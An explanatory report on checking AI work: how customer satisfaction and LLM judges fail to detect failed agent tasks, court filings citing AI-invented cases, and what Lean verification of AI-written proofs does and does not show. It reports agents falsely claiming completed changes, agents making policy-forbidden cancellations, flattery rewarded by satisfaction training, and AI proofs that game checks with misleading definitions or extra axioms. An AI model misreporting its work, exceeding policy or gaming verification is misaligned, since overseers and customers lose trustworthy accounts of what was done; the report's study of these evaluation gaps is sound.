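- The *satisfaction rater* played an ordinary shopper. It saw only the messages a customer would see and rated how the conversation felt.

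Three people also rated 150 transcripts on seven-point scales. They too saw only the customer's view and did not know which agent they were rating or whether it had succeeded.

### The panel's ratings

The panel gave 40 of the 150 conversations a satisfaction rating of 5 or higher. The paper's counts let us compare these with the other 110.

| Panel's satisfaction rating | Task succeeded | Task failed | Failure rate |
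|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

The panel's satisfaction did not change the estimated chance that a task had failed. The panel was satisfied with 27% of the failures (23 of 86, its false acceptance rate) and 27% of the successes (17 of 64). Adding raters or requiring higher ratings can strengthen a weak signal, but neither would have helped here. The three raters already agreed closely, so more raters would probably have given much the same verdicts, and success did not become more common as ratings rose. Ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better.

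The near match between 57.5% and 57.3% is partly luck. With only 40 satisfied conversations, the true failure rate among them could plausibly be from about 42% to 71%. The correlation across all 150 conversations is firmer evidence. It was slightly negative (−0.147), which makes a useful positive relationship unlikely in this sample.

In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to change all their pending T-shirt orders to a small purple V-neck. The agent made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly but left one order unchanged, then told the customer that both had been changed. The panel gave it 5.5 out of 7. Both LLM ratings were 7, so even the judge that could see the tool calls did not penalize the false claim.

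Bodhwani and colleagues also tested 12 versions of one agent, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same prompt and tools. They deliberately degraded four of them by limiting reply length, steps or errors so tightly that the agent could rarely finish a task. The success rate was 0.66 for the best-equipped versions and 0.05 for the degraded ones. The informed judge's score fell from 0.54 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while satisfaction changed little. The panel's average, for example, fell from about 3.8 to 3.3 out of 7.

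That average obscures a difference among the four degraded versions. People rated three of them below all eight working versions. Those three had a cap on reply length, which can visibly cut off a message to the customer. The fourth had to stop after six steps. It completed no tasks, yet its average rating of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12, because each message read as helpful until the conversation ended. Each average comes from only about a dozen conversations, but the pattern makes sense because people can mark an agent down for a broken message but have no way of seeing its database entries.

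### Evidence access

In the main test, agents failed in 40.2% of conversations. Among the 1,460 that the informed judge accepted, the failure rate was 20.0%. The judge accepted about a fifth of all failures and just over half of all successes, so it was useful but also rejected many good conversations. Among those that the satisfaction rater accepted, 32.7% had failed. That is somewhat below the base rate, but over its whole scale the rater could not separate successes from failures. Given one of each, it would rate the success higher 49% of the time, compared with 73% for the informed judge. (This measure is called AUC, and guessing scores 50%.)

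Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence rather than the model's capability. Their comparison supports this but can't prove it, because the two raters also had different instructions. A model asked to judge whether a task was resolved might do better than one asked how a chat felt, even with the same transcript.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, using agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. A simulated user rated each result when the agent delivered it, then again after seeing what had changed on the site. The AUC of the ratings rose from 0.62 to 0.76. Among 800 failed tasks, the simulated user at first believed 56% were complete, but only 27% after seeing the changes. The rater and the question stayed the same, so the new evidence probably caused the improvement.

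Inaccurate reports from the agents made the simulated user's first judgment worse. Li and colleagues looked at 205 failures in which the user had not asked the agent to stop early. The simulated user judged the task done 55% of the time when the agent's final message misreported the outcome, and 41% of the time when the message was accurate. After seeing the site, it still judged 33% of the misreported tasks to be done.

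*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that a judge reading only a transcript cannot recover database records, files or the results of running a program, because they lie outside the text. The paper proposes a judge that can query the environment before deciding. The type of evidence also matters. In tests reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge did better when it was given the source material the model had used to produce its output. Adding only a reference answer did not help, and balanced accuracy was 0.552, compared with 0.565 when the judge saw only the output.

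Other experiments show that a judge can miss a failure even when it has the evidence. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge that saw only the transcript missed 12 of 27 safety violations and raised no false alarms on 50 clean runs. When it also had the complete server logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found something similar on τ²-bench itself. Im ran 2,160 conversations and had two people label 120 of them. In 11, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. An LLM judge passed 10 or 11 of these, even when it had the policy or the full transcript. A stronger model passed six. Given the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. The weaker judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with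 the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations, so repeating its judgments would not have exposed the problem.

A rule that uses no model caught all 11 by checking only whether the task required a database change and whether one occurred. The benchmark's answer key showed whether a change was required, but a live service has no answer key. To get the same benefit, a company would have to write its policy as rules, and some policies are hard to write that way. *Claw-Eval* therefore uses a fixed rule for every criterion that can be written as one and leaves the rest to an LLM judge.

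Access to evidence explains much of why satisfaction fails as a measure of success, but it is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one. The judge also needs the relevant evidence in a usable form and instructions to assess the outcome.

### Ranking agents and measuring success

The informed judge was much better at comparing agents than at judging single conversations. Its ranking of the 25 configurations had a 0.94 correlation with the ranking by success rate. Bodhwani and colleagues call this *ranking validity* and distinguish it from *construct validity*, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to measure.

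Averaging a score over many conversations can rank agents roughly correctly even when the score is a poor guide to any one conversation, because more capable models tend to write more smoothly and also complete more tasks. The satisfaction rater could not tell successes from failures, yet when two agents' success rates differed by at least 0.1, it ranked the better agent higher about 90% of the time.

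Satisfaction scores no longer rank agents by task success when conversations go smoothly but tasks fail. At the higher randomness setting, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 had almost the same satisfaction scores, 5.60 and 5.57 out of 7, but Qwen3-32B succeeded on 37% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 74%. The informed judge scored them 2.54 and 5.51, respectively.

The informed judge had trouble with agents of similar quality. The 25 configurations form 300 pairs, two of them exact ties.

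| Difference in success rate | Pairs | Informed judge preferred the worse agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 211 | 0.9% |
| Less than 0.1 | 87 | 31.0% |

The judge got about 29 of the 298 pairs wrong, nearly all of them close pairs. These errors barely lower a correlation computed over the whole range, because swapping two neighbouring agents hardly changes a ranking that runs from 28% success to 87%. But a company choosing which agent to release is usually comparing neighbours, such as last month's agent and a slightly revised one.

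Some of the 31% may come from noise in the measured success rates rather than from the judge. For 21 of the 25 agents, the success rate has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.05. For the other four, all Llama models, the success rate's standard error is 0.06. The database check therefore can't reliably show which agent is better in many close pairs either. The 31% also has a wide 95% interval, from 11.6% to 50%. Each wrong choice lowers measured success by less than ten points, a loss that a company might accept in one release but not in repeated ones.

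Averaging all four judges in the study did not help. The average also got 27 of the 87 close pairs wrong, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

A free exact check records only whether the conversation ran to completion. Among the deliberately degraded agents, it tracked success slightly better than the paid judge, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.80 respectively. But in the main test, only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures involved a conversation that had broken off. The check is reliable for that fault but covers almost none of the others, so a developer who took a pass as evidence that nothing else had gone wrong would be trusting it too much.

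Bodhwani and colleagues recommend using the free check on every change and the judge for coarse comparisons. They recommend repeating the full database audit when the judge, the simulated customer or the pool of agents changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal. They also warn against optimising for satisfaction, because an agent can earn a higher satisfaction score without completing more tasks, much as training GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.

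### How far the result carries

The panel's 150 conversations were chosen to include fixed proportions of successes and failures, and they appear to come from the deliberately degraded set. Their 57.3% failure rate therefore does not estimate how often deployed agents fail. The selection also means that the panel's 57.5% and the informed judge's 20.0% come from different collections of conversations. When the informed judge was compared alongside the panel, 47.6% of the conversations it accepted had failed, so its advantage was much smaller.

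The panel members were also third parties to the conversations, and they were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". This instruction is reasonable for isolating the experience, but it encourages raters to set the outcome aside. A real customer can change their mind about the service after receiving the wrong T-shirt.

The customers were simulated, which may make the agents' work too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on the original τ-bench. Agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who volunteered more information and pushed back less.

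Bodhwani and colleagues tested this by replacing their simulated customer with a model from another developer. The ranking of agents stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.93. On 216 retail conversations with the degraded set of agents, 69.8% of those the satisfaction rater liked had failed, up from 52.9% with the original customer. Bodhwani and colleagues compare both figures with a tolerable rate of 20%. But the overall failure rates were 79% with the new customer and 68% with the original, so satisfaction was a weak signal of success on this set. In a second test, on mathematics tutoring, 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated at least 8 out of 10 ended in a wrong answer, but without the failure rate for all the conversations, this can't show that the ratings were uninformative.

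The model-scored part of the retail check changed the result in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied. The airline check has no such part, yet 62.1% of the airline conversations that the satisfaction rater rated favorably had failed, compared with 24.1% in retail.

The airline figure may partly reflect that the check measures success for the airline rather than for the customer. When policy forbids what a customer wants, the agent should refuse. In Im's runs without extra safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. A customer who gets a cancellation that policy forbids has good reason to be pleased, but the check correctly counts the conversation as a failure for the airline. Bodhwani and colleagues call this a failure of "the customer's task", which is misleading.

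The check can also be wrong. In a τ²-bench case described in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the agent correctly added fares of $402 and $306, but failed because the benchmark required the number 1628 in the reply. In another case, described by Anthropic and quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the agent noticed that a passenger with an unchangeable basic economy ticket could upgrade the cabin and then change the flight. It lost credit because the benchmark's expected answer was a refusal. Other errors favor the agent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, since the expected result is often an unchanged database.

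Zhou and colleagues found a mismatch much like the one in *GAUGE*. Their participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. They take this as a sign that exact matching misses what people count as success, while Bodhwani and colleagues take a similar mismatch as a sign that people miss failures. Both are probably right about some conversations, but neither set of totals shows how many. Random errors in the check can't explain everything, because they would also have hidden the informed judge's ability to tell success from failure. But some errors aren't random, since an agent that finds an unexpected but legitimate way to help a customer will tend to get both a high rating and a failing mark.

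### Satisfaction as a goal in its own right

A company may reasonably want customers to feel respected and to understand what happened, even when the answer is no. Bodhwani and colleagues describe satisfaction and task completion as complementary and recommend measuring both. A database comparison can't detect that an agent was rude or asked for the same order number three times.

A fixed specification can also differ from what the user asked for. In one task used by Li and colleagues, a user hiring a freelancer wanted to confirm the price before the agent sent an offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user rated the result 5 out of 5, but the check recorded a failure because no offer had gone out. Stops that users had requested made up 11.2% of the cases in which rephrasing a task in a user's own words lowered the score. Even when agents met every requirement of a rephrased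 task, the simulated user gave the top rating only 62.7% of the time.

Sometimes the user's judgment is close to being the ground truth. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) studied a system that writes research reports tailored to the reader. It did well on automated measures such as citation accuracy, but complaints from 21 researchers who used it revealed nine common kinds of error that those measures had missed, such as overstating a reader's expertise or proposing too narrow a search. LLM judges were no better at predicting which outputs users would like than always guessing the more common answer.

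Satisfaction does track success in some studies, usually where the user can see more of the result. In the information-gathering tasks used by Li and colleagues, the result is the answer itself, and the simulated user's rating correlated with the task score at 0.59. The simulated user also knew the full original request, which makes judging easier than it is for many real users. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) covers about 5,000 conversations, rated by real users, in which an assistant guided them through practical tasks. Users who completed a task gave the highest average rating, 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.44 overall. The correlation between rating and progress was only 0.26, and it may exist partly because unhappy users give up early.

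The best commercial example is Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports live A/B tests of five of its support agents. For card deliveries, a satisfaction score based on whether customers would recommend the service rose by 37 percentage points over earlier versions of the agent, and the share of cases resolved without a human rose by 29. Satisfaction improved for all five agents and the resolution rate for four. Unlike *GAUGE*, these tests involved real customers with real problems. But both measures are averages for whole agents, so they could rise together even if a customer's satisfaction were only weakly related to whether that customer's problem was fixed. And a case counts as resolved when no human had to step in, which can include cases where the customer wrongly believes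 the problem is fixed. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise satisfaction by passing difficult cases to human staff, but fewer cases are then resolved automatically.

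## Court filings that cite invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions, and each citation gives the details anyone needs to find the decision. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free site where people can look up a decision by its citation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that developers can also use CourtListener to check every citation in a document at once. The software, available since 2024, compares them with more than 18 million known citations and flags any it can't find.

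Courts still receive filings that cite invented cases. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim in New York, in which lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts that when the other side and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

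An unusually large number of people have a reason to check a court filing. The lawyer who signs it vouches for it, the opponent gains by finding a mistake, and the judge may rely on it. So difficulty in checking is rarely why an invented case gets through.

### Three cases from 2026

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer sued a small city in Mississippi over unpaid legal fees. Lawyers on both sides filed documents citing cases that AI had invented. According to Legal Cheek's *US judge stops case after lawyers on both sides cite AI-hallucinated cases* (2026), the court tried to verify the authorities that the plaintiff's lawyers cited and found that several did not exist. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* reports that the judge warned both sides in December 2025.

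Either side could have exposed the other's invented citations with a few minutes of lookups, but apparently the court raised the problem. Opposing lawyers are a good safeguard only if they read the citations, and both sides here had the same habit, which Judge Sharion Aycock called a "practice of blindly relying on technology". On 8 June 2026 she cancelled the trial and removed all four lawyers from the case. She also barred two of them from practising in the district for two years and imposed fines totalling $8,000, as Mealey's *Judge Boots 4 Lawyers From Case After Both Sides Caught Misusing AI* (2026) reports.

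In the English case, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, the invented citation came from a public authority, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales. The CPS had charged a boy over an alleged offence when he was 11, and his lawyers asked it to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 decision, *R v J*, which does not exist. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

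Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed the written reasons on 7 October and that the boy's lawyers discovered within about a week that the case was invented. The case had been in the CPS's file for more than five months. The CPS told the *Guardian* that the error came from online legal research, and the newspaper understands that an AI summary in the search results contained the fictional case. The judgment does not mention AI.

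The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that her legal points did not appear in that decision either. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes their reasoning. The deciding question was whether the principles she had attributed to *R v J* were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticism of the rest and found no error in the law. A lookup would have shown that the source was fake, but not whether the law was right.

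In an earlier CPS case, more people had missed the invented citations. Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026) describes an extradition appeal in which two invented authorities first appeared in the CPS's grounds of opposition. A junior barrister repeated them in a further document, and nobody noticed them when the court decided whether the appeal could proceed. They were discovered before the full hearing. Each new document probably made the citations look more reliable, since a reader could assume that whoever wrote the last one had checked them.

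The New Mexico case involved invented evidence instead of invented case law. A lawyer appealing his client's murder conviction gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and asked it to summarize the trial. His brief to the state's Supreme Court then included police testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story, quotes one invented detail, that the gunman wore "dark pants and a white shirt".

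The facts to check were in the trial record, so CourtListener would not have helped. But the lawyer had a transcript and could have searched it for each witness's name in minutes. He told the court he had expected "a bulletproof summary". Reuters did not report who first noticed the inventions. In August the court ordered the lawyer to explain them, and in September it fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. His client, who is serving a life sentence, now has a public defender, and the appeal is still pending.

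### Existence, quotation and support

Even when a cited case is real, the brief may misquote it or misstate what it decided. Different checks catch these errors.

| Question about a citation | What settles it |
|---|---|
| Does the decision exist? | A citation lookup |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | A search of its text |
| Has a later court overturned it? | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
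| Does it support the point? | Someone reading it |

The lookup and the text search are exact. A citator is partly exact, because the overturning of a judgment is recorded, but whether a later case has weakened an earlier one can be debatable. Free Law Project is testing its own citator against examples labelled with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a decision supports a point, though some claims that it does are plainly wrong.

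In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware case about the advance payment of legal fees, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected version (Vice Chancellor Lori Will, 2026).

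The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without quotation marks. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people who manage something on others' behalf) nearly always have financial interests aligned with those they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision from 2002, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer insisted that the authorities "are real" and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. Will replied that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" about false citations.

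The quotation marks had made the error easy to prove, because anyone could search the decision for the words. The correction removed them but left an equally false claim about what the case means, which no lookup or text search can settle. A judge who looked up every citation in the corrected brief would have found *Perconti* but could still have missed the false claim.

In November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalize his firm. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he had used. He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

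Lawyers made the same kind of correction in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, decided in Oregon in December 2025. They deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly established. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, the judge called this a cover-up. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If this is a trend, errors are becoming more common in the part of a filing that takes longest to check.

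### A rule-based checker and three labels

Fixed rules can give the same verdict every time and still miss most fabrications. In a small simulation from July 2026, a program scored citations by fixed rules, without using a language model. Each citation started with 100 points and lost points for the age of the source, features of its web domain, suspicious wording, or coming from a known problem site. The program rejected citations that scored too low.

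On its first run, the checker was given only genuine sources, such as government portals and scientific journals, and accepted them all. On the second, it was given about 48 genuine sources and 52 fabricated ones. It rejected 19 of the fabricated sources and none of the genuine ones, so a rejection was strong evidence of fabrication. But it accepted the other 33 fabricated sources, a false acceptance rate of 63%. Fabricated sources made up 41% of the 81 it accepted, compared with 52% before any checking, so an acceptance was only weak evidence that a source was genuine.

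These rates probably don't carry over to real documents. The designer wrote the fabricated sources by hand, their ages followed a different pattern from the genuine sources' ages, and the keyword rules targeted conspicuous misinformation. Invented health claims that avoided the obvious words often passed. The program also never checked whether a source existed. Its rules were exact, but they measured proxies for reliability. A lookup in a register of publications would probably have caught many of the 33.

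The designer concludes that a checker should not assume that everything it fails to reject is sound, and proposes three labels. A citation is *verified* if it passes all the required checks, *rejected* if it fails at least one, and *unresolved* if the system lacks the information or authority to decide, for example because it can't retrieve the source or tell whether the source supports the claim. An unresolved claim goes to a person instead of counting as a pass.

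Applied to the court cases, the labels would look like this:

| Citation | Exists? | Quoted words present? | Supports the point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R v J* in the CPS's reasons | Rejected | Nothing to search | Nothing to read |
| Real case with an invented quotation (first *Leiske* brief) | Verified | Rejected | Unresolved until someone reads it |
| Same statement without quotation marks (corrected brief) | Verified | No quotation to check | Unresolved until someone reads it |

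A checker that could only pass or fail a citation would have failed the first *Leiske* version and passed the corrected one, although both made the same false statement. With the third label, the corrected version counts as unresolved, and the reader knows that someone still has to read the case. But almost every legal citation, including the correct ones, would start out unresolved on whether the case supports the statement. Busy readers might ignore a label they see so often, so a useful system would have to direct them to the few propositions on which the argument depends.

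The label "unresolved" is also useful when a lookup finds nothing, because the citation may be invented, it may contain a typing error, or the decision may be missing from the database. Academic references have the same problem. Most of the references that *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* first reported as phantoms should have been labeled unresolved rather than rejected.

Even at the paper's corrected rate of about 0.14%, an AI survey paper with 150 references would have about a one in five chance of containing at least one fabrication, if fabrications were spread evenly. A research paper has no opposing counsel, and a reviewer has much less to gain than a litigant from looking up every reference.

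### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common they were. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

To be included, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court, not just an opponent, must have found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Most entries involve invented citations, but he also records false quotations, misrepresented cases and fabricated exhibits.

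The database counts only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about. It can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it leaves out fabrications that went unnoticed and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. Some entries record a warning or an order to explain rather than a punishment.

Vaquill AI analysed an October 2026 copy, which had 2,184 entries. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries, about a fifth, recorded a professional sanction. Most lawyer entries don't identify the AI tool, but 117 do, and roughly 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers.

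Such counts depend heavily on the rules for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 British entries by late October, compared with the two or three cases Lee knew of in February 2025. It includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of entries and lawyers for 18%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee told the *Guardian* that the true number could be far higher, because many lower court decisions are never published.

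### Whether sanctions or lookups change behaviour

Well-publicised fines have not brought down the number of cases. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023, the year of *Mata*, to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But AI use also grew over that period, so sanctions could have made each user more careful even as the total rose. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

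The penalties are also modest. Among the 158 lawyer entries with a recorded sum, the median was $3,000, including awards of the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. People who represent themselves, the largest group in the American data, aren't subject to professional discipline.

Courts often punish lawyers most harshly for how they respond after someone notices an invented case. In *LNU v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the lawyers had defended the invented cases and quotations as typing errors. The court indicated that an admission and an apology might have led to a lighter penalty. This gives lawyers a stronger reason to admit invented citations quickly than to check their citations before filing.

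Internal rules have a mixed record too. The CPS told the *Guardian* that its AI policy requires human checks for accuracy, and the Delaware firm had both a policy and a training programme. In each case the rule depended on someone doing a check that nobody else confirmed. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers, in which people failed to validate AI output mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. If lawyers are similar, a high chance of being caught should lead to more checking than a large fine would.

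Charlotin's count suggests some improvement in 2026. It fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. That seems more plausible than a delayed response to fines, which courts had been imposing for about three years while cases multiplied. Some assistants can now look up real cases on CourtListener instead of producing them from memory.

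Part of the fall may disappear as more decisions are added. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but Charlotin had counted only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least some of the additions seem to belong to earlier quarters. The recent figures will probably rise. Courts also take months to rule on a filing, so a change in lawyers' habits would appear late in the data.

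A fall in recorded cases could also mean that errors have become harder to notice. An invented case is easy to prove once someone looks, but an opponent and a judge who both recognise a real case's name can miss that it has been misdescribed. Suppose better tools prevent 100 invented citations but leave 50 misdescribed cases, of which courts catch only 10. The database would show a large improvement even though the courts had missed 40 false propositions. Nobody has measured these numbers for real filings, and the Fifth Circuit's remark about false quotations and statements of law is only one court's impression.

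None of these figures isolates the effect of automatic lookup. A fair test would have some courts run every new filing through a lookup while similar courts kept their current procedures, with people reading a sample of the cited decisions in both groups. The reading would be essential because a lawyer whose citation failed the lookup might replace it with a real case and keep the sentence, as happened with the quotation marks in *Leiske*. It would also show whether judges read citations less carefully once a computer had passed them.

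The Fifth Circuit considered a different remedy, requiring lawyers to certify how they had used AI, but did not adopt it. Such a certificate would add little, because lawyers already vouch for the law in a filing by signing it. A lookup at filing would not depend on the lawyer's care. It could stop a case like *R v J* before anyone relied on it, but it would still let *Perconti* through.

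## AI mathematics checked in Lean

In mathematics, a program can check whether a claim is supported, which a citation lookup can't do. Lean, the proof assistant that Ding and colleagues place in their top tier, checks that every step of a proof written in it follows from earlier ones. In 2026, AI systems produced Lean proofs of famous open problems, and some of these proofs were millions of lines long. Many came with a prose paper, and readers had to work out how much of the paper the Lean check covered.

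### A theorem written as code

Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical statements and proofs as well as ordinary programs. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives this two-line example:

```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
#print axioms demo_honest
```

The first line names the theorem, states it after the colon and proves it after the `:=` sign. The proof, `rfl` (short for reflexivity), means that both sides compute to the same number. If someone changes the 4 to a 5, Lean reports an error. The second line lists the axioms (unproved assumptions) the proof uses, and here there are none.

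In longer proofs, authors usually leave some steps to *tactics*, programs that search for the missing steps and assemble a complete proof. Authors also build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code from a language model, "untrusted search".

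### What a pass depends on

Lean's kernel can have bugs. A proof can also rest on unacceptable axioms, because an author can add any statement as one, including the theorem to be proved. Most mathematicians accept Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second turns equivalent objects into equal ones, and the third, the axiom of choice, provides an element of any non-empty collection. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall an earlier result that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Doubting Lean's foundations is therefore much the same as doubting set theory.

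Lean does not check whether the definitions and the statement match their intended meaning. It can prove a theorem about "prime numbers" in a file that defines 1 as prime, and the proof will be valid for that definition. Sonny wrote seven tiny files that all build successfully. One is the example above, and the other six are misleading, most of them because they appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5.

| Trick | Files | What catches it |
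|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| An extra axiom, or a placeholder instead of a proof | 2 | The list of axioms |
| Skipping the kernel | 1 | Running the kernel again on the finished proof |

An automatic check exposes three of the six. The other three pass every kernel because their proofs are valid. Lean's reference manual likewise distinguishes between whether a statement has a proof and whether it is the statement the author intended. The manual also tells users to apply the strictest checks to unreviewed AI proofs and to treat them as possibly "malicious", meaning that the code may exploit bugs or mislead the reader.

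### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, sets out four questions to ask before believing that someone has checked a theorem in Lean. It rejects two common reactions to the release. Some people concluded that every paper with Lean code must be correct, and others that the code showed very little, since Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems are known to game their tests.

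The first is whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code neither stated nor proved the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper, and the post's author suspects that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

One of these papers claims to prove in full generality Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The post calls this corollary an impressive result in itself, but verifying it in Lean does not settle the conjecture. theHigherGeometer (2026), writing on a social network for mathematicians, believes that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

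According to the post, around 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code. That would be about 325 papers, while the figure of 290 counts theorems, and the post doesn't explain how the two fit together. Several papers may share a theorem, or some of the code may not contain a theorem that the author thought worth counting. The difference matters little here, because the 38 exceptions are 12% or 13% of the total, depending on which figure is used, and between about 35% and 40% of all the papers came with code that states their main theorem.

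OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. This is weak evidence that the Lean papers are more reliable. Even if errors were equally common in both groups, all three would come from the papers without code about one time in six, and more often if the same mistake ran through all three. The better reason to trust a checked theorem is that the kernel would have rejected the wrong sign. That reason doesn't apply to the 38 papers whose main theorem is missing from the code, though a reader who saw only the words "with Lean code" would probably trust them just as much.

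### How hard it is to check a statement

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually compare a formal statement with a paper quickly, but small slips are easy to make. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that, for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* of at least 3,

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

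Readers may have far more to check in newer mathematics, because Mathlib lacks many of the definitions. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file containing the theorem's statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked how Tau Ceti defines the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

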